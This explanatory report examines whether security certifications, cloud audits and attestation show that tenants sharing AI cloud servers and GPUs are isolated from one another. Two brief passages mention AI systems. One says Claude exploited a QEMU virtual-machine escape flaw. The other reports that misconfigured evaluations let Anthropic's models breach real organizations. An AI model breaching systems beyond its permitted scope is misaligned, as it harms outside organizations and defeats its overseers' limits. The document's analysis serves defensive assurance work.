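In another comment, a respondent asked for hardware like an IOMMU to stop a partition from using a device it controls to bypass the kernel. Without that protection, the respondent argued, only trusted partitions should have access to the device. Others asked for explicit treatment of side channels between processor cores, and one pointed out that many processors run firmware that has more privileges than the kernel and that the kernel has to trust but cannot inspect. Any profile for AI servers would have to address the same problems, as well as the GPU's own firmware.

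### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

One product cannot show whether certification works in general. A larger comparison would count the vulnerabilities published for every certified product after its certification and check whether products certified at higher levels have fewer. The sec-certs project has automated much of this work by matching certificates to the US government's National Vulnerability Database. It reports that some certification requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This correlation is useful, but it could mislead in several ways.

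Matching certificates to entries in a vulnerability database is difficult. The sec-certs entry for INTEGRITY-178B gives the product's name as a long string that includes the software version, card and processor, while a vulnerability database might list the same software under a shorter name. A program that matches only the name may assign a flaw to a certificate whose version never contained it. It may also miss flaws in components. Red Hat Virtualization, for example, is built on KVM, so a flaw in its hypervisor may be listed under the Linux kernel.

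The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look. Suppose a popular hypervisor and an obscure separation kernel each contain 40 serious flaws. Over several years, outsiders have a 25% chance of finding any given flaw in the popular product and a 1% chance in the obscure one. The popular product will have about 10 published flaws. The obscure one has a 67% chance of having none at all:

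0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

A clean record is therefore what a buyer should expect from the obscure product, even though it has just as many flaws.

Product type can distort the comparison in a similar way. The highest levels are practical mainly for small products, which would probably have fewer flaws anyway. Suppose that small products average 1 published flaw and large ones average 10, and that the level makes no difference. If 90% of high-level certificates go to small products, the average for those certificates is

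0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

If only 10% of low-level certificates go to small products, the average for low-level products is 9.1. The high-level products then appear almost five times as secure, although certification contributed nothing. A fair study would compare products of the same type, size and popularity, but few hypervisors are certified, and even fewer at high levels. A cloud customer therefore can't use these statistics to determine how much safer an EAL4 hypervisor is than an EAL2 one.

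### From a published flaw to a certificate

One can also start from a flaw and check whether it affected a certified product. It did only if the certified version contains the faulty code, the target of evaluation includes that code, and an attacker can reach it under the evaluated settings.

The KVM flaw that went unnoticed for sixteen years is in code older than the certificate that Red Hat Virtualization 4.3 received in 2022, so the certified release may have contained it. If it did, neither the scripted tests nor the evaluators' fuzzing caught it. The code's age isn't proof, though, because Red Hat maintains its own versions of KVM, and the flaw may depend on a feature, such as nested virtualization, that was switched off in the evaluated configuration.

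VMware's ESXi hypervisor is a more serious example, because attackers were already exploiting three flaws in it when VMware's owner, Broadcom, released fixes in March 2025. Someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine, as a cloud tenant has, could use one flaw to run code in the host process that serves that machine, and another to get from there into the host's kernel. The third leaked memory from that process.

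The affected releases included ESXi 7.0 and 8.0, but this does not establish whether a certified version was affected. Broadcom publishes many builds of each release, so a buyer would have to compare the exact build named in a certificate with the fixed builds.

A flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit raises the question of what a certification covers. The toolkit gives containers access to a server's GPUs, and many AI services depend on it. In July 2025, the security company Wiz described how a malicious container could take control of the host because a privileged part of the toolkit trusted settings from the container. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

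NIAP's virtualization profile does not cover containers, so a certificate for the underlying hypervisor would have remained accurate. But the hypervisor would have protected tenant A from tenant B only if their containers ran in separate virtual machines.

### A fixed product is a different product

After a flaw becomes public, the developer has to change the software, and the certificate does not cover the new version. A provider may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate.

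Certification bodies have two main ways to update the certificate. For small changes, the developer can apply for maintenance (also called assurance continuity), in which the authority reviews an account of the changes. Larger changes require a new evaluation. *Common Criteria Updates*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, notes that developers applying to NIAP must submit the security target with every change marked. If NIAP has withdrawn the profile, it decides whether the product is still eligible for maintenance, so a developer can lose this option through no fault of its own.

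Nutanix's evaluation took two and a half years. The tested hypervisor's build number appears to begin with a date in March 2023, which would make the build almost three years old when the certificate came out. A customer who ran only that build would have gone without every fix released in between.

The size of the backlog is easy to estimate. If a developer fixes f flaws a year, and each fix waits d years for certification, then on average the certified version will be missing

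f × d

fixes. With one fix a month and a delay of two and a half years, as in Nutanix's evaluation, a provider that runs only certified versions will have 30 known flaws on its servers at any time. With a two-month maintenance review, it will have 2. A new evaluation of an existing product would probably be faster than the first one, but even six months would leave 6.

These flaws are more dangerous than unknown ones because attackers can work backward from the published fix, as Claude may have done in Calif's escape from QEMU. If models can turn a fix into a working attack within days, a patching delay that was tolerable in 2015 may now be too long.

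Fixes can also introduce new flaws. An earlier change to QEMU turned a harmless miscalculation into a way out of the virtual machine, and the next security update could contain a similar mistake. If each of 12 fixes a year had a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one would do so is about 22%. But a new flaw would at least start out unknown, whereas attackers already know about the 12 that the provider would otherwise leave open. In most cases, the provider should install the fix first and deal with the certificate afterward.

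Maintenance can also miss old flaws. If the authority reviews only what changed, nobody searches the rest of the code again with better tools, so a product could pass several maintenance reviews with a flaw from its first version. Renewal after a fixed period is meant to deal with this, and by the time of the dispute between Green Hills and SYSGO, the countries that recognize each other's certificates had adopted a five-year limit. Five years is still a long time given how quickly tools for finding flaws have improved.

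A customer can ask for more than the rules require. The provider could promise to install fixes for serious security flaws within a set number of days, whether or not the new version has a certificate. The hypervisor's developer could send each fix to the laboratory when it sends it to customers, along with the results of rerunning all the isolation tests. AWS's machine-checked proofs would suit this arrangement well. For software without such proofs, the customer needs to know which version is running on the server now and how it differs from the version the laboratory examined.

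## Audits and attestation of a running AI cloud

A certificate covers one version of a product, but a cloud provider keeps changing its fleet of servers. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2026) certified version 8.0g of VMware's ESXi hypervisor at EAL4+, and the certificate is valid until February 24, 2031. A provider that installs security fixes will be running a later version long before then.

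Suppose a provider updates its hypervisor every month and takes ten days to install each update across all its hosts. For about a third of the year, two versions are in use, and tenant A's job may start on either. That year, the provider probably adds servers with newer processors, updates GPU firmware and changes its switch partitions thousands of times. Auditors can check how the provider manages these changes, and a tenant can use attestation to find out which software a particular machine started.

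### Evaluating a product in somebody else's cloud

Common Criteria evaluators normally install a product on a machine they control. In March 2022, the CC in the Cloud Technical Work Group (2022) noted that Common Criteria still had no defined and accepted method for evaluating products that run in a cloud. The group, now the CC in the Cloud Technical Community, has members from certification bodies, laboratories and vendors. It first publicly released its guidance for cloud evaluations on February 6, 2024. According to Common Criteria's *CC in the Cloud*, the group does not meet the criteria for an international technical community, the kind of body that writes shared protection profiles, but the board that develops the standard supports its work.

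A product that runs in a cloud is difficult to evaluate because the cloud provider controls the platform. A laboratory can rent a virtual machine, install the product, test it and read the developer's design documents. It usually can't examine the provider's hypervisor, firmware or switch settings, and the provider may move the virtual machine to a different host between tests. The evaluators therefore have to treat most of the cloud as part of the product's environment and make assumptions about it, perhaps supported by the provider's audit reports.

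Tenant A wants evidence that the provider's isolation works, but evaluators of a product in the cloud would normally assume that it does. The working group said in 2022 that its project was not meant to replace the certification of services.

Applus+ Laboratories' *Common Criteria Certification for Cloud Services* describes the practical problems in one evaluation, which used a profile for software that manages mobile devices. The profile's discussion of cloud environments helped the evaluators interpret some of its assumptions. But the profile had no functional requirements or test activities written for the cloud, which made exact conformance harder. NIAP acknowledged that some of the issues needed more analysis before it could resolve them.

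If the developer moves such a product to another provider, test results for its logins and audit records may still apply, as long as the product works the same way there. Test results for the underlying isolation would not apply, because the new provider has its own hypervisor build, settings and staff.

### The same hypervisor on a new processor

The 2026 virtualization profile sets rules for when a hypervisor's results on one machine apply to another. The vendor claims equivalence, and NIAP and its validators decide whether to accept the claim.

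A laboratory may have tested a hypervisor installed directly on one generation of a processor family, and a provider may now want to run it on the next generation, which has the same architecture and some extra instructions. The two generations can still be equivalent, depending on whether the hypervisor follows the same path through its code when it carries out each security function in the profile.

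| Change in the new processor | What the hypervisor does | Equivalent for the function concerned? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster cores and larger caches | Runs the same code | Yes |
| New encryption instructions | Ignores them | Yes |
| New encryption instructions | Uses them in place of its older routine | No |
| An extra level in the memory translation tables | Uses new code to map each virtual machine's memory | No |

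The processors are equivalent overall only if they are equivalent for every security function in the profile. So if the hypervisor uses the new encryption instructions, the equivalence claim fails even though the hypervisor's memory code is unchanged. The laboratory then apparently has to run the full set of tests on the new processor. For a minor revision of a host operating system, by contrast, evaluators need to retest only the functions it affects.

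A vendor can claim equivalence only with a product whose certificate is still valid. The security target must identify each tested processor by manufacturer, model number and microarchitecture, so a buyer can compare these details with the provider's servers.

Results for an Intel or AMD server can never be reused for an Arm server under these rules, because the instruction sets differ. They probably would not transfer between Intel and AMD either, because a hypervisor uses different instructions on each to start and manage virtual machines.

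The code-path rule makes sense for work that software does, but it is a poor test of isolation that depends on the processor. If two cores in the new generation share a cache where each used to have its own, tenant B may learn something about tenant A from timing, even though the hypervisor runs the same code. Under the profile's rules, the two processors could still count as equivalent. So could two servers with different types of memory, even if one type is more vulnerable to Rowhammer.

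### Two certified parts

A certificate is a conditional statement. If the environment meets the assumptions, the product does what its security target claims. Write E₁ for the hypervisor's assumptions and G₁ for what it guarantees, and E₂ and G₂ for the same things in the GPU. The two evaluations then support

E₁ → G₁ and E₂ → G₂

To conclude that both guarantees hold, somebody must also show that the assumptions E₁ and E₂ are true. The GPU's guarantee can sometimes supply the hypervisor's assumption, but only if the two match exactly. Suppose the hypervisor's security target assumes that GPU memory is empty when a new tenant arrives, and the GPU's security target claims that a reset empties the memory. Both products can pass evaluation even if no software ever orders the reset.

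Assumptions can also be circular. The hypervisor's guarantee that it assigns the correct GPUs may assume that the service VM has activated the correct partition, while the service VM's guarantee that it activates the correct partition may assume that the hypervisor gave it the correct GPU numbers. If the numbers are wrong from the start, B may be connected to A's GPU even though both products meet their claims. Evaluators can avoid this circularity by starting from a state in which both guarantees hold, such as one where the switches block all traffic, and then applying the step-by-step argument that verifiers use for sequences of hypercalls.

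The table applies this to the example server.

| Layer | Evidence a buyer might get | Assumption passed on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and the provider's own control software | Audit of how staff approve and record changes | The table matching GPU numbers to hardware addresses is correct | Independent tests of the code |
| Network cards and network | Audit; the provider's own tests | Installed settings match the design | Attacks by a tenant on card firmware |
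| Hypervisor | Certificate, design review, perhaps a proof | Processor, firmware and IOMMU work as specified | Later versions, and devices outside the evaluation |
| Processor, IOMMU and firmware | Vendor documents, published reviews and attack research | The provider has installed updates and switched on the IOMMU | Undiscovered side channels; hands-on tests of device isolation |
| GPUs | Vendor documents, attack research, attestation of firmware | Something resets each GPU between tenants | Closed firmware |
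| NVSwitches and service VM | Printouts from nvswitch-audit | Fabric Manager stays correct when tenants send it packets | Hostile testing of that interface |
| Tenant's own virtual machine | Attestation; the tenant's own tests | All the layers above work | Flaws in the tenant's software |

Extra evidence is worth most where the existing evidence is weakest. Imagine a buyer who is 99% confident in each of six layers and 70% confident in the switches. If the layers fail independently and one failure is enough to break isolation, the chance that all seven hold is about 66%:

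0.99⁶ × 0.7 ≈ 0.66

An expensive new evaluation that raised confidence in the hypervisor to 99.9% would raise overall confidence by less than one percentage point. Raising confidence in the switches to 90% would raise overall confidence to about 85%. These percentages are guesses, but a buyer who already has a good hypervisor certificate should probably ask about the switches before asking for a higher EAL.

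### What service auditors examine

The EU adopted EUCC, its Common Criteria scheme, on January 31, 2024. Roschier's *Cybersecurity Act* explains that EUCC certifies hardware and software products, such as chips and smart cards. Buying an EUCC-certified hypervisor does not give a provider a certificate for its cloud.

EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". The high level covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5, and to meet AVA_VAN.3 a product needs to resist only attackers with enhanced-basic attack potential. The label can therefore be misleading, because the European Commission says it means the product passed the highest security tests.

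Service auditors examine a provider's controls, meaning its procedures and settings for managing risks. The German framework for these audits is C5, a catalogue of criteria from the BSI. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. SOC 2, a framework from the American accountants' institute AICPA, has the same two types. FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services.

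| Scheme | What the examiners look at | Period | Tests of tenant isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUCC | One version of a product | The evaluation; the certificate may last for years | Only if the security target claims isolation |
| C5 Type 1 | The provider's description of its controls, and their design | One date | A separation criterion, but no prescribed attack |
| C5 Type 2 | Records and samples of the controls in operation | Usually several months to a year | As Type 1, with evidence that the controls operated |
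| SOC 2 | Controls that the provider has chosen to meet general criteria | One date or a period, as with C5 | Depends on the controls chosen |
| FedRAMP, traditional process | A long federal list of controls | Initial assessment, yearly reassessment and monthly scans | Penetration testing includes attacks by one tenant on another |

centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) announces that the audit firm ADVANTA reviewed the description of the company's control system for one cloud service and confirmed, in a report dated June 12, 2026, that centron met the C5 criteria. This Type 1 report is reasonable evidence that centron had planned suitable controls, but it doesn't show whether they worked in the following months. That would take a Type 2 report, which heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports is required by Germany's digital healthcare system.

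The C5 criterion on separation is also fairly general. The 2020 edition, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Separation of Datasets in the Cloud Infrastructure*, requires providers to keep customers' data on shared resources "securely and strictly separated", following a documented approach based on a risk analysis. An additional criterion covers zones in the storage network. An auditor might accept a sound design document, the matching settings and records of who changed them. The criterion does not require the auditor to try to escape from a virtual machine. ITU's *Cloud computing* similarly calls for "appropriate isolation" of tenants' resources, which leaves a lot to the provider's judgment.

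BSI published a new edition of C5 on April 7, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026), it has 168 criteria in 17 areas, including new ones for container management, confidential computing and the separation of clients. The new edition applies to audits that begin on or after June 1, 2027, which is why centron could still use the old one. Based on the draft, the audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025) expected the new edition to be more specific about separating environments and managing vulnerabilities. That could help tenants on shared servers if auditors ask for test results as well as documents.

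FedRAMP comes closest to testing the boundary between tenants, but how thoroughly it does so depends largely on the test plan. A team with a few weeks might try to reach another tenant through the network and the management interface without attempting a hypervisor escape or testing the GPUs. FedRAMP has also been moving toward more automated evidence, so a buyer should check what a particular approval required.

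Catalogues for AI services may not fill the gap. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* adds criteria such as robustness, data quality, explainability and bias, which concern the AI service more than the isolation between customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, released in June 2026, is for infrastructure providers. Before relying on an audit under it, a tenant would want to know whether the auditor examined GPU resets and switch partitions.

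### How much a sample can miss

A Type 2 auditor cannot read every record from a year of operation, so the auditor picks some. Imagine that the provider changed its switch partitions 10,000 times during the year, that 1% of the changes were wrong, and that the auditor examines 25 at random. The chance that none of the 25 is wrong is

0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

The report would then probably mention no exceptions, although 100 changes had put tenants at risk. The auditor would need to examine about 300 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 100.

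Sampling is better for finding out whether a control exists at all than for finding rare errors. If the provider never recorded its partition changes, the auditor would discover this from the first few requests. For rare errors, it makes more sense for the provider to have software check every change. The auditor can then examine that software and confirm that it raises an alarm when given deliberately wrong settings.

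### The unfinished European cloud scheme

EUCS, the EU's planned certification scheme for cloud services, could eventually give those services certificates like the ones issued for products. The EU has not adopted it, so no provider can hold an EUCS certificate yet.

The European certification scheme has been delayed mostly by disputes over foreign control of providers. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* reports that approval was on the agenda for a meeting of national experts on June 18, 2024, but was removed the weekend before. Member states disagreed about criteria for sovereignty and whether each country could add its own.

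On January 20, 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026), certification schemes under the proposal would cover only technical risks and be voluntary unless another law required them. A final draft of EUCS was still pending. The Commission expects work on EUCS to resume and says that the revised act and a separate Cloud and AI Development Act will address the sovereignty questions.

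That second act is also still a proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The Commission proposed it on June 3, 2026, and Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. If EUCS has to wait for both laws, the first certificates are unlikely before 2028. The act's four levels of sovereignty concern matters such as where data are stored and who owns the provider, so a provider could reach the top level and still connect B to A's GPUs by mistake.

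Parts of the technical work are already usable. iTeh Standards' *Three-level approach for a set of cybersecurity requirements for cloud services* describes a European specification with 20 categories of requirements at three levels, Basic, Substantial and High, each more detailed and rigorous than the last. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/TS 18072:2025* (2025) covers the bodies that would certify cloud services. It provides for surveillance, recertification and special evaluations after the initial one, which suits a changing service better than a single examination. BSI also built the EUCS Substantial requirements into C5:2026, so German auditors will use them from 2027 whatever happens to EUCS.

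### From start-up to the tenant's comparison

An audit describes how a provider ran its service over some past period, while attestation gives a tenant evidence about the machine it is about to use.

It begins with a measured start-up. A security chip holds a register that software can add to but cannot set freely. Before each component c starts, the software already running computes the component's hash, which changes if any bit of the file changes. The chip then updates the register:

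new r = H(old r ‖ H(c))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. If the machine starts its firmware, then a boot loader, then an operating system, the final value depends on all three and on their order. An attacker who swaps the boot loader changes the final value, and has no practical way to find a later component that would change it back. The chip signs the value, and the tenant checks the signature and compares the value with one it has approved. The tenant should also send a fresh random number for the chip to include in what it signs, because otherwise a dishonest host could replay an old report.

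AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* shows how a customer can attest a virtual machine on a commercial cloud. The customer builds a machine image, the template from which a virtual machine starts, and obtains its reference measurements during the build. The customer then launches a virtual machine from this image with NitroTPM, AWS's virtual version of the TPM security chip. Tools inside the machine produce a signed attestation document, and the customer compares its measurements with the reference values.

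AWS's key management service can make the comparison automatically. Tenant A could encrypt its model weights and write a rule that lets the service decrypt the weights' key only for a machine whose measurements match. The service encrypts its response with a public key that A's machine supplied in the attestation document, so another machine that intercepts the response cannot read it. If somebody modifies the image to copy the weights elsewhere, the measurements change and the machine never gets the weights' key.

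All of this concerns the software inside A's own virtual machine, not the host's hypervisor, so it is weak evidence about tenant B. On the example server, A would also need signed measurements of the host firmware, the hypervisor and the service VM. GPU confidential computing can add a report on the GPU's firmware. The 2026 virtualization profile defines a requirement for a measured launch of the platform and the virtualization software, so a buyer can check whether a hypervisor's security target includes that requirement.

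The provider would then have to publish reference values for each release. A laboratory could help by publishing the measurement of the exact version it examined. A tenant could compare that value with the one from the running server to check whether the certificate applies to the server's software. At present, tenants generally have to trust the provider on this.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

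A matching measurement identifies the software, but the approved software may have a serious flaw. QEMU versions with the flaw that Claude exploited for Calif would have produced valid measurements. Measurements taken at start-up also stay the same if an attacker later takes over a running program.

The list of approved values therefore needs constant upkeep. Suppose a flaw in hypervisor build 41 becomes public, and the provider takes ten days to replace it with build 42 at a steady rate. If A removes build 41 from its list immediately, its jobs can start on only 30% of the hosts after three days. If A waits until the provider has finished, its jobs may run for up to ten days on software with a publicly known flaw. A tenant with valuable weights might accept fewer hosts, while one that runs a public chatbot might prefer to wait.

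Attestation can also miss a bad setting. The provider changes the GPU table after start-up, so two of its entries could be swapped while every program on the example server still matches its approved value. Mistakes in settings that no software certificate covers can have serious consequences. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had allowed its models to breach real organizations.

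### Evidence about settings

For the example server, the most useful evidence would probably be a signed record of every change of tenant. It would list the hardware addresses of each virtual machine's GPUs, the links between GPUs as read from the switches, the memory that the IOMMU lets each GPU reach, and whether each GPU completed its reset. It should also include settings that earlier attacks have shown to matter, such as error correction and nested virtualization. Software can compare each record with the intended configuration before the tenant's job starts and block the job if they differ.

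The timing of the checks matters as much as their content. If a bad setting lasts t days and somebody checks every T days, where t is less than T, the chance of catching it is about t/T. A monthly check has about a 10% chance of catching a bad setting that lasts three days, while a daily check is certain to catch it.

These records come from the provider's own software, so a flaw in that software could both cause a wrong setting and record it as correct. An auditor can avoid relying on the records by renting both halves of a server and trying to send data from one half to the GPUs in the other. The auditor can also fill the GPU memory with a recognizable pattern, end the rental, and look for the pattern after renting the same GPUs again. This extends the profile's test for reused disk space to GPU memory, and it puts no other customer's data at risk.

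The provider has to cooperate with the test, because an ordinary customer cannot choose which GPUs it gets. But the provider should not tell its operations staff when the test will happen, or they may prepare the server being tested with unusual care. A tenant can check much less on its own. From inside its virtual machine, tenant A can check that it has four GPUs and that they can reach one another, but not whether a fifth GPU, in tenant B's half of the server, can reach them too.
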